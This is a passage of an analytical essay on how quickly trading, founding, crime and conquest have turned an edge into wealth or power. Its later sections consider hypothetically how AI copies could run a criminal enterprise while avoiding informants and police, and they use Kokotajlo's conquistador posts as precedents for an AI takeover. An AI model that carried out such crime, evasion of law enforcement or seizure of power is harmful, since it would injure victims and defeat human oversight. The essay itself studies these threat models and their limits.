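Q is the amount the trader buys, V is the total amount traded in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility, and c is a constant near one. If σ is 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the stock's price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on every order for every frequently traded stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. Their data identified the trading desk behind each order, so they could combine a desk's successive purchases into one large purchase. They then estimated the power of Q that best fitted the price movements. The average over 2,299 sets of stock data was 0.489, close to the 0.5 of a square root. The same method also gave 0.489 in a simulated market where the law held exactly, so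 the small shortfall comes from the method. For 1,293 active traders measured individually, the average was 0.493. The constant c averaged 0.84 across stocks.

Other markets give similar results. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found that the law held for futures on European shares, across order sizes that varied by a factor of 10,000. Vasaikar's *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found that it fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line did, with c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. This evidence is weaker than the Tokyo study's, because the data were anonymous and Vasaikar had to infer which orders belonged together.

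The law determines the most profitable size for a trade. Suppose a trader expects a price to rise by α, and treats the whole price movement that she causes as a cost on every unit she buys:

profit = Q × (α − c × σ × √(Q ÷ V))

Buying more increases Q but shrinks what she keeps on each unit. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives α = 1.5 × c × σ × √(Q ÷ V), and solving for Q gives the best size:

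Q* = V × (2α ÷ 3cσ)²

If the expected gain α is 0.5%, daily volatility σ is 2% and the impact constant c is 1, the most profitable purchase is 2.8% of daily volume, or $28 million in a stock that trades $1 billion a day. Price impact cancels two-thirds of the expected gain, leaving the trader about $46,000. If she buys 2.25 times as much, it cancels the whole gain. A trader with $10 billion can therefore earn no more from this opportunity than one with $28 million.

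A trader with twice the edge, an α of 1%, has a best size four times as large and earns twice the profit on each dollar, so her best profit is eight times as large, about $370,000. Halving c quadruples the best profit. The formula also overstates the cost somewhat, because the trader buys her first shares before she has moved the price much and so pays, on average, about two-thirds of the final movement. Correcting for this makes the best size and profit 2.25 times as large, but doubling the edge still multiplies the profit by eight.

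Now suppose she finds an opportunity like the one with α of 0.5% every trading day, across markets that together trade $500 billion a day. Using the original formula, she can invest about $14 billion and earn about $5.8 billion a year. If she started with $1 million and multiplied it by seven every year, she would have $14 billion in just under five years. After that her profits would stop growing. Her wealth would rise by about 40% in the next year, but by only about 8% a year ten years later, unless she found another use for the money. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to Medallion's profits of $5.7–8.9 billion a year from 2010 to 2018 on about $10 billion.

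### Single large bets: Soros and Paulson

Some of the most famous trading profits came from single bets that escaped the usual limits on size. In September 1992 the fund manager George Soros bet that Britain could not keep the pound above its agreed minimum value against other European currencies. His fund borrowed pounds and sold them, and made about $1 billion when Britain gave up on 16 September and the pound fell. Selling that much would normally have pushed the price down before the fund had finished, but the Bank of England was buying pounds to hold the price up. The opportunity ended when the Bank stopped, and Soros could not create another through skill, because it depended on a government defending the wrong price.

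John Paulson, another fund manager, bet against risky American mortgages in 2007. Banks and investors who thought the mortgages were safe took the other side cheaply and in huge amounts, and Paulson personally earned $3.7 billion. He found that success hard to repeat. His fund grew to $36 billion in 2011 but had shrunk to $10 billion by 2017 (Fortune, 2017), after bad bets on drug companies and probably withdrawals by investors who had lost confidence. His success had attracted far more money than one firm could invest as profitably.

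Others have run into trouble as they grew. Elfenbein (2005) wrote in *The Medallion Fund* that no hedge fund had ever exceeded about $22 billion, the size at which the managers Soros and Julian Robertson began to lose money. Paulson's fund passed that size within six years, and News Anyway puts the hedge fund firm Citadel at $71 billion in 2026. Larger markets and more varied strategies have raised the limit on a fund's size, though nobody has repeated Medallion's returns at Citadel's size.

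Hindsight also flatters both bets, because few people have heard of the traders who staked a great deal on one event and lost.

### Fortunes in founders' shares

Small changes in what investors expect can greatly affect a founder's wealth. In a standard simple model, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. Suppose a company will earn $100 million next year and investors want a 10% return. If they expect no growth, the company is worth $1 billion. If they expect profits to grow by 8% a year indefinitely, it is worth $5 billion. A founder who owns half gains $2 billion from that change in expectations, before profits have risen. If investors later lower their forecast to 5%, the company is worth $2 billion and the founder loses $1.5 billion.

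The table compares some of the largest and fastest-made fortunes, without adjusting for inflation. The early sums are uncertain, and the row for Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, uses an assumed starting sum of $1 million.

| Person | Start | Peak | Time | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John D. Rockefeller, oil | a few thousand dollars, 1863 | about $900 million, 1913 | 50 years | about 3 years |
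| James Simons, trading | $14 million, 1988 | $26.2 billion, 2020 | 33 years | 3 years |
| Elon Musk, several companies | about $180 million, 2002 | $1.45 trillion, 2026 | 24 years | 22 months |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, cryptocurrency | $1 million, 2017 | about $26 billion, 2022 | just over 4 years | 3.5 months |

Rockefeller's fortune peaked two years after the break-up of his company, Standard Oil. Like Musk, he owned a large share of a business that kept growing for decades. Both fortunes grew much more slowly than Kelly's 7x a year. Rockefeller and Musk's advantage over Simons is that an oil company or a carmaker can absorb far more money than a short-term trading strategy.

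Musk has the largest fortune on record. Forbes estimated his wealth at $188 billion in January 2021 and $1.45 trillion on 16 June 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026), so it doubled about every 22 months, the same pace as since 2002. The growth was very uneven. TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune* (2026) reports that a rival index, Bloomberg's, put his wealth at only $461.7 billion in December 2025. It roughly tripled in the next six months, with the largest jump around SpaceX's listing in June.

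Six weeks after its peak, Elon Musk's fortune was below $700 billion, according to Hullinger (2026), in *Musk's wealth sinks as SpaceX shares slide*. It passed $1 trillion again in early October, and on 3 December both indexes put it at about $900 billion. Shares in SpaceX and Tesla make up more than 98% of his wealth, according to the Standard's *Elon Musk regains trillionaire status on SpaceX, Tesla rally*. A ranking of fortunes therefore mostly reflects share prices. In November 2026, the fortune of Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang fell by $44 billion and Michael Dell's by $35 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026).

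### How the wealthiest usually got there

Famous founders are a poor guide to how people generally become rich. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2024) uses tax and income records for the whole Norwegian population from 1993 to 2019. It takes the richest 0.1% of households in each age group and traces their wealth back over 26 years. Those aged 50–54 had on average 124 times the country's average wealth, or about $54 million. In their mid-twenties, the same households already had about seven times the average.

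About a quarter of this group, whom the researchers call the "Old Money", had been in the richest 0.1% of their age group since their twenties. The "New Money", at the other end, began with more debts than assets and inherited almost nothing. Their shares in businesses returned 18% a year, against 8.5% for the Old Money, and their wealth as a whole returned 12.2%. Money doubles in about four years at 18% and about six years at 12.2%. The New Money got rich fastest between their late twenties and 40, and then more slowly.

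The Norwegian data suggest that the share of gains reinvested matters more than people tend to think. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* calculates how much of the wealth gap between the New Money and middle-wealth households would disappear if the New Money had saved, earned and inherited like the middle-wealth group. Higher saving explained 50% of the gap, higher returns 38% and higher pay 13%, while inheritance made a slightly negative contribution. The paper counts a business owner's unrealised gains as income, so profits left in the company count as saving. By their early fifties, the richest 0.1% had saved about 80% of everything they had earned.

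The data also show signs of capacity limits. Yearly returns on business shares exceed 16% for some households within the richest tenth but fall to 11% for the top 0.1%. The researchers think this happens because a good entrepreneur's business earns less on each additional dollar as it grows. Their model, which includes this effect and a stronger wish to save among the rich, reproduced the two groups' histories better than five standard models did.

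The 18% is the return successful owners earned, so it is a poor guide to what a new business can expect. The researchers also followed households forward from their starting wealth and found that those who began rich kept earning higher returns. Norwegian tax records value private companies close to book value, so they miss most of the premium that investors pay for expected growth. The records are good evidence of how businesses build wealth over decades, but weak on fortunes like Musk's.

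### How paper wealth disappears

The standard estimate of a founder's fortune values all the founder's shares at the latest price, but only a few shares have traded at that price. A founder who sold everything would need to find many more buyers. By the square-root law, selling 25 days' worth of normal trading in a stock with a daily volatility of 2% would lower its price by about 10%, although researchers have mostly tested the law on much smaller orders. Buyers may also take the sale as a sign that the founder expects trouble. Selling also gives up votes, which is why, according to Lautier in *Fortune d'Elon Musk*, Musk keeps his shares and borrows against them when he needs cash.

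Investors' doubts alone can do the same damage, even if the founder sells nothing. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *The nail that sticks out gets hammered first* that Musk's fortune fell by $79.7 billion in early November 2026, while other big technology stocks were rising, because investors feared that politicians would retaliate against him.

Bankman-Fried lost his entire fortune. In late 2017 he started a trading firm, Alameda Research, which bought bitcoin in the United States and sold it in Japan, where the price was higher. The price gap closed within weeks. In 2019 he started FTX, which investors valued at $32 billion in January 2022. Much of his wealth was in FTX shares and in FTT, a digital token that FTX had created.

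On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk revealed that FTT, a token issued by the exchange FTX, made up a large part of the $14.6 billion of assets held by Alameda, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its own FTT. The token lost more than three-quarters of its price within days. Alameda had used FTT as security for loans, so the fall in price weakened its ability to repay them, and the fear of default pushed the price down further. FTX's customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days. FTX could not pay because it had secretly lent their deposits to Alameda, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried's fortune fell from about $16 billion to almost nothing in under a week, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

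His climb is the fastest in the table, but it is poor evidence of how fast an advantage can compound, because the original trade was small and short-lived and the later growth depended on investors' expectations and customers' money. An honest founder could not have lost customers' deposits this way. But any founder who borrows against shares faces some of the same risk, since a fall in the share price can force a sale that lowers the price further.

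### Whether an AI trader would meet the same ceiling

An AI system that traded better than any person would start with the same advantage as a human trader, cash that it can reinvest at once. It would also face the same market impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives the most direct evidence, again from Tokyo. The study scrambled the records of who had placed which orders and joined the orders into artificial large trades, which had the same effect on prices as real ones. Orders are anonymous, so other traders react to the buying itself and can't tell whether the buyer is a pension fund or a machine. The AI would have to gain by predicting better or by finding more things to predict.

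Profit from prediction has a limit, because nobody can gain more from a price movement than the movement itself. Suppose a stock's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. A trader who knew each day's change in advance, and always chose the best trade size, would earn about 100 times as much as the trader with an edge of 0.5%. In the invented $500 billion market, that would raise yearly profits from about $6 billion to almost $600 billion. The true figure would be far lower. The perfect trader would account for about 44% of all trading on an average day, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the law, and others would stop trading against someone who was always right. Still, the calculation suggests that an AI's maximum profit could be much higher than Medallion's, though not unlimited.

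Copying the AI would not help by itself. A thousand copies that buy the same stock for the same reason move its price as much as one trader a thousand times the size. Copies would add capacity only if they found different opportunities. An AI might be good at finding them, because it could study thousands of markets too small to cover a human analyst's salary. Ten independent sets of opportunities of equal size would allow ten times the profit.

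Competition would tend to reduce an AI trader's profits. The Economist reports that Renaissance's rivals already try to copy its trades. In fast markets, most of an AI trader's opponents would also be computers. If several companies had equally good AI systems, they would find many of the same patterns and trade on them until they were no longer profitable.

There is little evidence yet from funds that rely on modern AI. The hedge fund firm Bridgewater runs one that makes its decisions mainly by machine learning. According to Fortune (2026), that fund had raised more than $5 billion, and it gained 11% in 2025 while the firm's older Pure Alpha II fund gained 34%. One year's returns are weak evidence of skill, particularly when the two funds may have taken different amounts of risk. These results also predate the strongest current models.

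The ceiling on trading profits limits an AI trader's eventual wealth more than its early growth. With a Sharpe ratio of 2 and bets sized by the Kelly criterion, it could turn $1 million into $1 billion in about three and a half years, before capacity mattered much in large markets. To keep growing that fast, it would then have to move its profits into something that can absorb more money, such as a company, where customers, staff and suppliers would limit its growth.

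## How fast criminal enterprises have grown

The best-documented criminal enterprises mostly grew more slowly than the fastest lawful companies, and few lasted long, even though criminals avoid some of the costs and delays that lawful companies face. They pay no tax on what they hide, need no licences, and can sell illegal goods and services at prices that compensate for the risk. These advantages should make their wealth compound faster by raising returns and leaving more money to reinvest.

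| Enterprise | Start | Peak | Years to peak | Annual multiple | Reliability of figures | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín cartel (Pablo Escobar's fortune) | perhaps $100,000, 1976 | over $2 billion, 1987 | 11 | 2–2.5x | Poor: a magazine's estimate and a guessed start | Arrests, surrenders and killings, 1987–1993 |
| Silk Road (yearly sales) | $15 million, early 2012 | over $100 million, 2013 | 2.5 from launch | 5–7.5x | Fairly good: customer reviews and server records | Founder's arrest, 2013 |
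| Conti (ransoms) | 2020, with an older group's staff and money | at least $180 million, 2021 | under 2 | unknown | Estimates differ widely | Leaked records, 2022 |
| Madoff's fund (clients' balances) | about $0.44 billion, 1992 | $65 billion, mostly fictitious, 2008 | 16 | 1.4x | Good at the end, poor at the start | Clients' withdrawals, 2008 |
| OneCoin (total sales) | zero, 2014 | about €4 billion, 2016 | 2 | none, as it began at zero | Fair: company records cited by US prosecutors | Police action; founder vanished, 2017 |

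Silk Road has the most reliable growth rate in the table, but Anthropic grew faster in 2024, growing 9.4x from a similar size. OneCoin may have grown faster than both, but it was selling a worthless cryptocurrency.

### Silk Road and its successors

Silk Road was a website where strangers bought and sold illegal drugs for bitcoin. Ross Ulbricht ran it from January 2011 until police closed it in October 2013, according to the DEA's *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). He earned a commission on other people's sales, so he did not need to buy stock. His advantage was that buyers and sellers felt safer there than anywhere else.

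*Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) estimated Silk Road's sales from customer reviews. Sales averaged $1.22 million a month between February and July 2012. The site's commission, which averaged about 7.4% of the price, rose from $2,200 a day in March to about $4,000 a day in late July, which implies a doubling time of about five months. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) used a similar method and estimated sales of about $300,000 a day in 2013. This was 7.5 times the 2012 level 12 to 15 months earlier, so sales doubled every four to five months.

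The reviews are a better guide to the site's growth than to its size. An FBI contractor who analysed the site's own records told the court that lifetime sales were $213.8 million and commissions $13.17 million, IBTimes UK reported. If sales had grown smoothly between the two review-based estimates, the total would be less than half that. Part of the gap is probably because Soska and Christin counted one unit per review, however many the customer had bought. If the reviews missed a similar share of sales in both years, the growth rate is still about right.

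Both totals are far below the $1.2 billion that investigators first announced. They had valued all the site's bitcoins at the autumn 2013 price of about $125, although a coin was worth less than $22 on average when customers spent it. The same rise in price made Ulbricht's business look more profitable than it was. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reported in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Forfeiture Of $48 Million* that the government sold 144,336 bitcoins from his laptop for $48.2 million. At the average price when Silk Road earned its commissions, those coins were worth about $3 million, and the rest of their value came from holding them while the price rose.

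Ulbricht received a life sentence, which President Trump ended with a pardon in January 2025. Soska and Christin found that rival sites had replaced Silk Road's sales within weeks of its shutdown, and that by January 2014 total sales were far higher than before the shutdown.

Few of the rivals lasted either. By mid-2015 police had seized six of the 16 markets that Soska and Christin analysed in detail, and the operators of seven others had apparently run off with customers' money. Two had closed voluntarily and one was still open. Operators could make more by stealing than by staying open, because the site held each buyer's payment until the goods arrived and no court would make the operator hand it over. An operator who held two weeks of sales and charged a 7.4% commission would need about six months to earn as much as he could steal at once. If he expected the police sooner than that, stealing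 would be more profitable.

### Conti

Conti was a ransomware group that locked organisations' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021 (Krebs on Security, 2022). In February 2022 the group publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian researcher published almost two years of its internal messages.

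Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, used those messages to trace $77.9 million in ransoms paid to Conti and $31.2 million in expenses, mostly salaries. They could count only payments visibly linked to known addresses, and they consider their total incomplete. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had arrived at almost the same sum, $77 million, according to TechHQ's *Russia-based Conti raked in $77m in 21 months from ransomware*. The match is largely a coincidence, because Nikkei valued the group's bitcoins at their price when the messages leaked, while Gray and colleagues used the price on the day of each payment.

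Conti's expenses suggest that the higher estimate is closer to the truth. The group shared each ransom with the freelance attackers who had broken into the victim's network, and most often kept 20%. At that rate, its share of the traced ransoms would be about $16 million, half of what it spent. Either Gray and colleagues missed many payments, or Conti kept more than usual from the largest ones. It also had money left over from Ryuk, the group it grew out of.

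Conti's rise looks faster than it was because it had help from Ryuk. Some of its people had worked together since at least 2015, moving on to a new group when police broke up an old one. Counting from 2015, they took six years to reach $180 million a year. Nobody has a reliable figure for Conti's growth from its first year to its second.

### The Medellín cartel

Escobar began smuggling cocaine in the mid-1970s and later briefly held a seat in Colombia's Congress. The Medellín cartel was an alliance of several traffickers who pooled their shipments, and outsiders could buy a share in a load. Forbes put Escobar's fortune at more than $2 billion in 1987. If he started with $100,000 in 1976, his money grew about 2.5x a year. If he started with $1 million, it still grew about 2x a year. The guess about his starting money therefore matters less than the estimate of his final wealth, which nobody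 could audit.

Rough estimates put American cocaine consumption in the late 1980s at 300–600 tonnes a year, and importers sold the drug for something like $15,000–20,000 a kilogram. All the cocaine Americans used would therefore have earned importers $4.5–12 billion a year. Popular accounts credit the cartel with much more, $420 million a week, or about $22 billion a year. Writers reach totals above $12 billion by using street prices, but most of that money went to dealers further down the chain.

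Falling prices also limited the cartel's growth. As more cocaine reached the United States, the wholesale price fell by more than half during the 1980s, so traffickers had to ship more than twice as much to earn the same. Colombian and American authorities then removed the leaders one by one, ending with Escobar, whom police killed in December 1993. Rivals from Cali took over much of the trade.

### Why illegal firms stay small

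The economist Peter Reuter studied bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York in the 1970s, when officials believed that the Mafia controlled all of them. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), he reported finding many small firms that often did not last. One group had tried to fix prices among sports bookmakers and failed because it couldn't find and coerce all of them.

Reuter restated his explanation in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). Courts will not enforce an illegal firm's contracts, police can seize its assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. Police usually treat a minor offender leniently if he gives evidence against a more important one. Each new employee is therefore a possible informant, and the owner is the person most worth informing on.

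The owner of a criminal enterprise can keep employees from knowing about one another, pay high wages for loyalty, hire relatives or threaten people. Each of these methods costs money or limits the size of the firm. Even threats raise wages, because employees want extra pay for the risk of being punished by mistake. Splitting the work among small, separate groups also gives up the savings of a large workplace.

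Secrets quickly become harder to keep as a criminal group grows. Suppose that everyone who knows about a crime has a 1% chance each year of giving it away. Ten people would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year, but a hundred would have only a 37% chance. Conti had between 65 and just over 100 employees, and its records leaked twice in under two years, first through a disgruntled partner and then through the Ukrainian researcher. That is roughly the number of leaks expected from a hundred people at a 1% rate, although two leaks are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

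Reuter thought the lack of outside capital might matter most. A lender to an illegal firm can't see audited accounts, can't rely on a court to recover collateral, and may lose everything if the borrower goes to prison. Careful criminals can't prove they are careful, so lenders charge them the same high interest as reckless ones. The careful ones then stop borrowing, the remaining borrowers are riskier, and lenders raise their rates again. Most illegal firms must therefore fund their growth from their own profits.

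Illegal firms also struggle to outlive their owners. They can't advertise without alerting the police, so customers are loyal to the dealer they know. Someone who buys the firm can't be sure of keeping its customers or staff, so it is hard to sell. An owner who expects to be in business for five years has little reason to make an investment that pays off in ten.

Reuter considered whether bribery or violence could overcome these limits. A single police force could sell one operator a monopoly by arresting the others. But by 1970 at least three other agencies could investigate illegal gambling in New York, and the operators whom the police had targeted would have good reason to talk to them. A gang could drive out its rivals by force, but rivals can hire gunmen too. The gang might need so many men that their wages used up the profit, at least until its reputation alone kept challengers away,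 and that reputation would also attract the police.

His argument shows that illegal firms will be smaller than lawful firms in the same trade, but not how small. He also made an exception for heroin importers, who hardly needed lenders because one successful deal could double their capital.

A business like that can compound very fast, but arrest limits how long it can continue. Suppose each deal doubles an importer's money and carries a 10% risk of arrest and total loss. Ten successful deals would turn $1 million into about $1 billion, but the chance of completing all ten is 35%, or 11% if the risk per deal is 20%. Staking less, as Kelly's rule recommends, would protect a smuggler much less than a gambler, because police can seize his savings and put him in prison.

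### Frauds that pass as lawful firms

Frauds escape many of Reuter's limits as long as they look legal. Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, claimed to earn steady returns for his clients but paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, so his scheme ran entirely on outside capital. Banks served him, clients signed contracts with him, and most of the people who brought him money knew of no crime to report because they believed he was honest.

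Bernard Madoff's fraud grew slowly. In 1992 one firm that collected money for him owed investors about $440 million. When police arrested him in December 2008, his clients' statements added up to about $65 billion, of which roughly $17.5 billion was money they had deposited and not withdrawn. Net deposits therefore grew by about 1.3x a year, or less if he held much more in 1992 than that one firm had collected. Promising modest returns of about 10% a year probably helped the fraud last, since it gave clients less reason to ask questions.

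The invented profits eventually made the fraud impossible to sustain. If clients withdrew a tenth of their stated balances in a year, Madoff needed $6.5 billion of new money, more than a third of the money they had deposited and not yet withdrawn. During the 2008 financial crisis, they asked for about $7 billion within a short time, and he couldn't pay.

OneCoin grew much faster. Its founders sold a supposed cryptocurrency through a network of members who earned commissions for recruiting others, and took in about €4 billion in roughly two years. Growth depended on members finding new buyers who had not yet heard the warnings. Its founder, Ruja Ignatova, disappeared in October 2017, and a US court later sentenced her partner to 20 years in prison. A fraud can raise money as fast as almost any start-up, but every deposit also adds to what it owes.

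### Large cartels and state-backed theft

Mexico's Sinaloa cartel has lasted for decades and seems to contradict Reuter. In 2019 a US court ordered its former leader Joaquín Guzmán to forfeit $12.6 billion. Prosecutors calculated that figure by multiplying estimated quantities of drugs by average prices, so it measures sales rather than profit. Spread over about 25 years, it is roughly $500 million a year, which is large but modest compared with the companies in the earlier tables.

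The cartel's structure fits Reuter's account better than its size does. It is a federation of families and local groups, many of which can work independently, and it has depended on corrupt officials for protection. Informants have still done it great harm. Fourteen cooperating witnesses testified against Guzmán. In July 2024 one of his sons flew to Texas with Guzmán's old partner Ismael Zambada, who said he had been kidnapped, and American agents arrested both men.

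A government that steals faces fewer of these limits. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That was more than a hundred times Silk Road's total commissions. Police can't raid a hostile state's offices, and its hackers have few chances to defect. The state can also pay them out of its budget while they look for a target.

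But the proceeds don't compound, because a thief with $1.5 billion can't use it to steal $3 billion without finding another exchange that has enough money and a serious weakness. Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $660 million of cryptocurrency in 2023, $1.34 billion in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025. Without the $1.5 billion Bybit theft, the 2025 total would have been about $500 million, more than 60% below 2024. A single large theft can therefore make totals that depend mostly on luck and opportunity look like steady growth.

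### An AI outside the law

An AI system that did the work of a criminal group would most weaken the part of Reuter's argument about employees. People inform to shorten their prison sentences, an incentive that copies of an AI would not have. At the invented 1% rate, a group of 100 people could expect its first leak after about a year. If copies that never informed replaced all but five of them, the expected wait would be 20 years.

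Copies might not keep quiet. Copies with different instructions might behave differently, and police who captured one could question it thousands of times. Whatever made that copy talk would probably work on the others. Written messages could also expose them, as they exposed Conti's secrets without anyone having to confess. Copies that cooperate by exchanging messages could leave records, often on computers that belong to someone else.

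A criminal enterprise that replaced its employees with AI could still be caught through its customers. More than 100,000 people bought from Silk Road, and undercover agents made over 60 purchases from its sellers. An AI that sold illegal goods would have no better way than those sellers had to tell customers from agents, and an AI that extorted money would still leave victims who could call the police.

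Contracts would also remain a problem. An AI and its partners could not sue each other if one kept the other's money. Software can replace some contracts, for instance by releasing a payment only when two of three parties agree. Evolution, one of the markets Soska and Christin studied, advertised this protection, but it didn't work as intended and customers rarely used it. The operators took customers' money in March 2015. An AI might build such a system properly, but software can't check whether a parcel contains what the seller promised.

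The lack of credit would probably matter less. Gray and colleagues found that a Conti manager budgeted $146,294 a month for a team of 81, a small sum for a group taking millions in ransoms. An AI would need computing power instead of salaries, and could pay for it from early profits if each crime earned many times its cost. Like Reuter's heroin importer, it would have little need for a lender but would constantly risk losing everything.

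The danger of seizure might even grow with the number of copies. Police can't imprison software, and copies on other machines would survive a raid, but money is harder to protect. If every copy can spend the group's bitcoins, police who capture one copy may be able to take all the money. If only a few copies can spend it, the others must wait for those few to approve each payment, much as Reuter's segmented firms gave up efficiency for secrecy.

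An AI whose skill has lawful buyers would usually grow faster by selling to them than through crime. The investors who funded Anthropic could read its accounts and enforce their rights. An illegal firm could not have raised money on that scale unless it pretended to be lawful, and then it would have had to pass the same inspections.

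## How fast an advantage has become political power

How fast an advantage produces wealth is a poor guide to how fast it produces political power. Companies, traders and criminals can get very rich without gaining political power, and power can also come before wealth. In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards took the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas within a few years, and most of their wealth came afterwards.

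### Three conquests in the early 1500s

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small force with a modest edge can win power quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. They reasoned that China is far more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would need to be enormously more capable than a person. Kokotajlo calls this "The China Argument" in comments on a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, he offered three conquerors from the same generation as counterexamples.

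Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés gathered allies on the way, entered the city in November and took the emperor, Montezuma, hostage. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, who had tried to cancel the expedition, sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors, but the people of the capital rose against his men and drove them out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and the city fell in August.

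His army had grown 160- to 400-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months, as fast as Anthropic's revenue in the year to mid-2026. This comparison overstates his power, because the allies followed their own rulers and could leave, as some did, and almost all joined in the last year.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. According to Macmillan's textbook section *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he had about 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom, executed him in 1533 and took the Inca capital, Cuzco, later that year with the help of local allies. Complete control took much longer. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom they had installed as puppet emperor,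 led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

In 1506 the king of Portugal and his commander Afonso de Albuquerque planned to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513. Merchants could therefore still send spices to Europe through the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century they were sending a great deal, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that Afonso completed the plan by 1513. Still, Afonso secured a chain of ports in under ten years, against enemies who had more cannons than he did in several battles.

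The Spaniards had steel weapons and armour, horses and guns, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked, but Kokotajlo doesn't think this fully explains the conquests. Men in armour still died, and gunpowder ran short. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this before. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa.

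Kokotajlo had read only Wikipedia articles when he wrote this, so he tested it against William Prescott's 1,400-page nineteenth-century history. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* (2020), he wrote down predictions before reading the book and graded them afterwards. He had been 90% sure that Pizarro learned from Cortés, and he read in the book that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had heard nothing about Mexico.

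The test supports Kokotajlo's claim about experience less well for Mexico than for Peru. The Aztecs had excellent information about Cortés from the moment he arrived, and Kokotajlo couldn't decide whether they had been worse at diplomacy. But they misjudged Spanish tactics and never quite learned to stop cavalry with pikes. Kokotajlo had expected steel armour to matter most, but after reading the book he put horses first. He also thought that the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been necessary for victory. The test is weak because his predictions were rather vague and he judged them himself, using one old book.

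### What the conquerors owed to others

Native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. A commenter on the talk, relying on the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that Mexico's peoples were often hostile to one another and wanted allies against the strongest local power. The rulers of Tlaxcala, a city-state and old enemy of the Aztecs, could reasonably see the Spaniards as useful recruits for their own war. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status after the conquest. Kokotajlo wrote that the Spanish betrayed their allies and broke their treaties, but later added that he wasn't sure this was true.

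He accepts that the allies were essential and bases his explanation on them. He argued in the talk that a military takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror offers people a leader they expect others to rally behind too, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A commenter compared this to an epidemic. If every ally helps to win over more than one other, the conquest spreads until it runs out of people. A small advantage could then start the spread, and how far it went would depend mostly on the size of the region.

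Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler used the Spaniards' quarrels to win instead. He credits the Spaniards' cunning in part, but mostly "other things", which he doesn't specify. One of them was probably support from overseas. Kokotajlo writes that the conquerors won more or less without help from home, but ships kept bringing men, horses and weapons, and Cortés's largest reinforcement was the force sent to arrest him. The Tlaxcalans had no such supply. Afonso was a royal governor, so his conquests belonged to a state from the start.

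The conquerors' own power didn't last either. Cortés was probably the wealthiest man in the Americas, but the Spanish crown curtailed his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541. The lasting gains went to Spain, which already had an army, courts and a treasury.

Critics of the original post argued that European diseases were the main reason for the conquests. Kokotajlo added the caveat that small forces can succeed "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. He pointed out that disease played no part in Afonso's success and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He also argued that an empire that lost 90% of its strength would still be vastly stronger than a few hundred men. A critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people can hardly organise itself.

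Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and that he had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. The dates partly support this. Smallpox reached Mexico with the force from Cuba in 1520, months after Cortés had entered the capital, so it can't explain how he got in. But Restall doubts that Cortés was in control during those months, and thinks Montezuma went on ruling.

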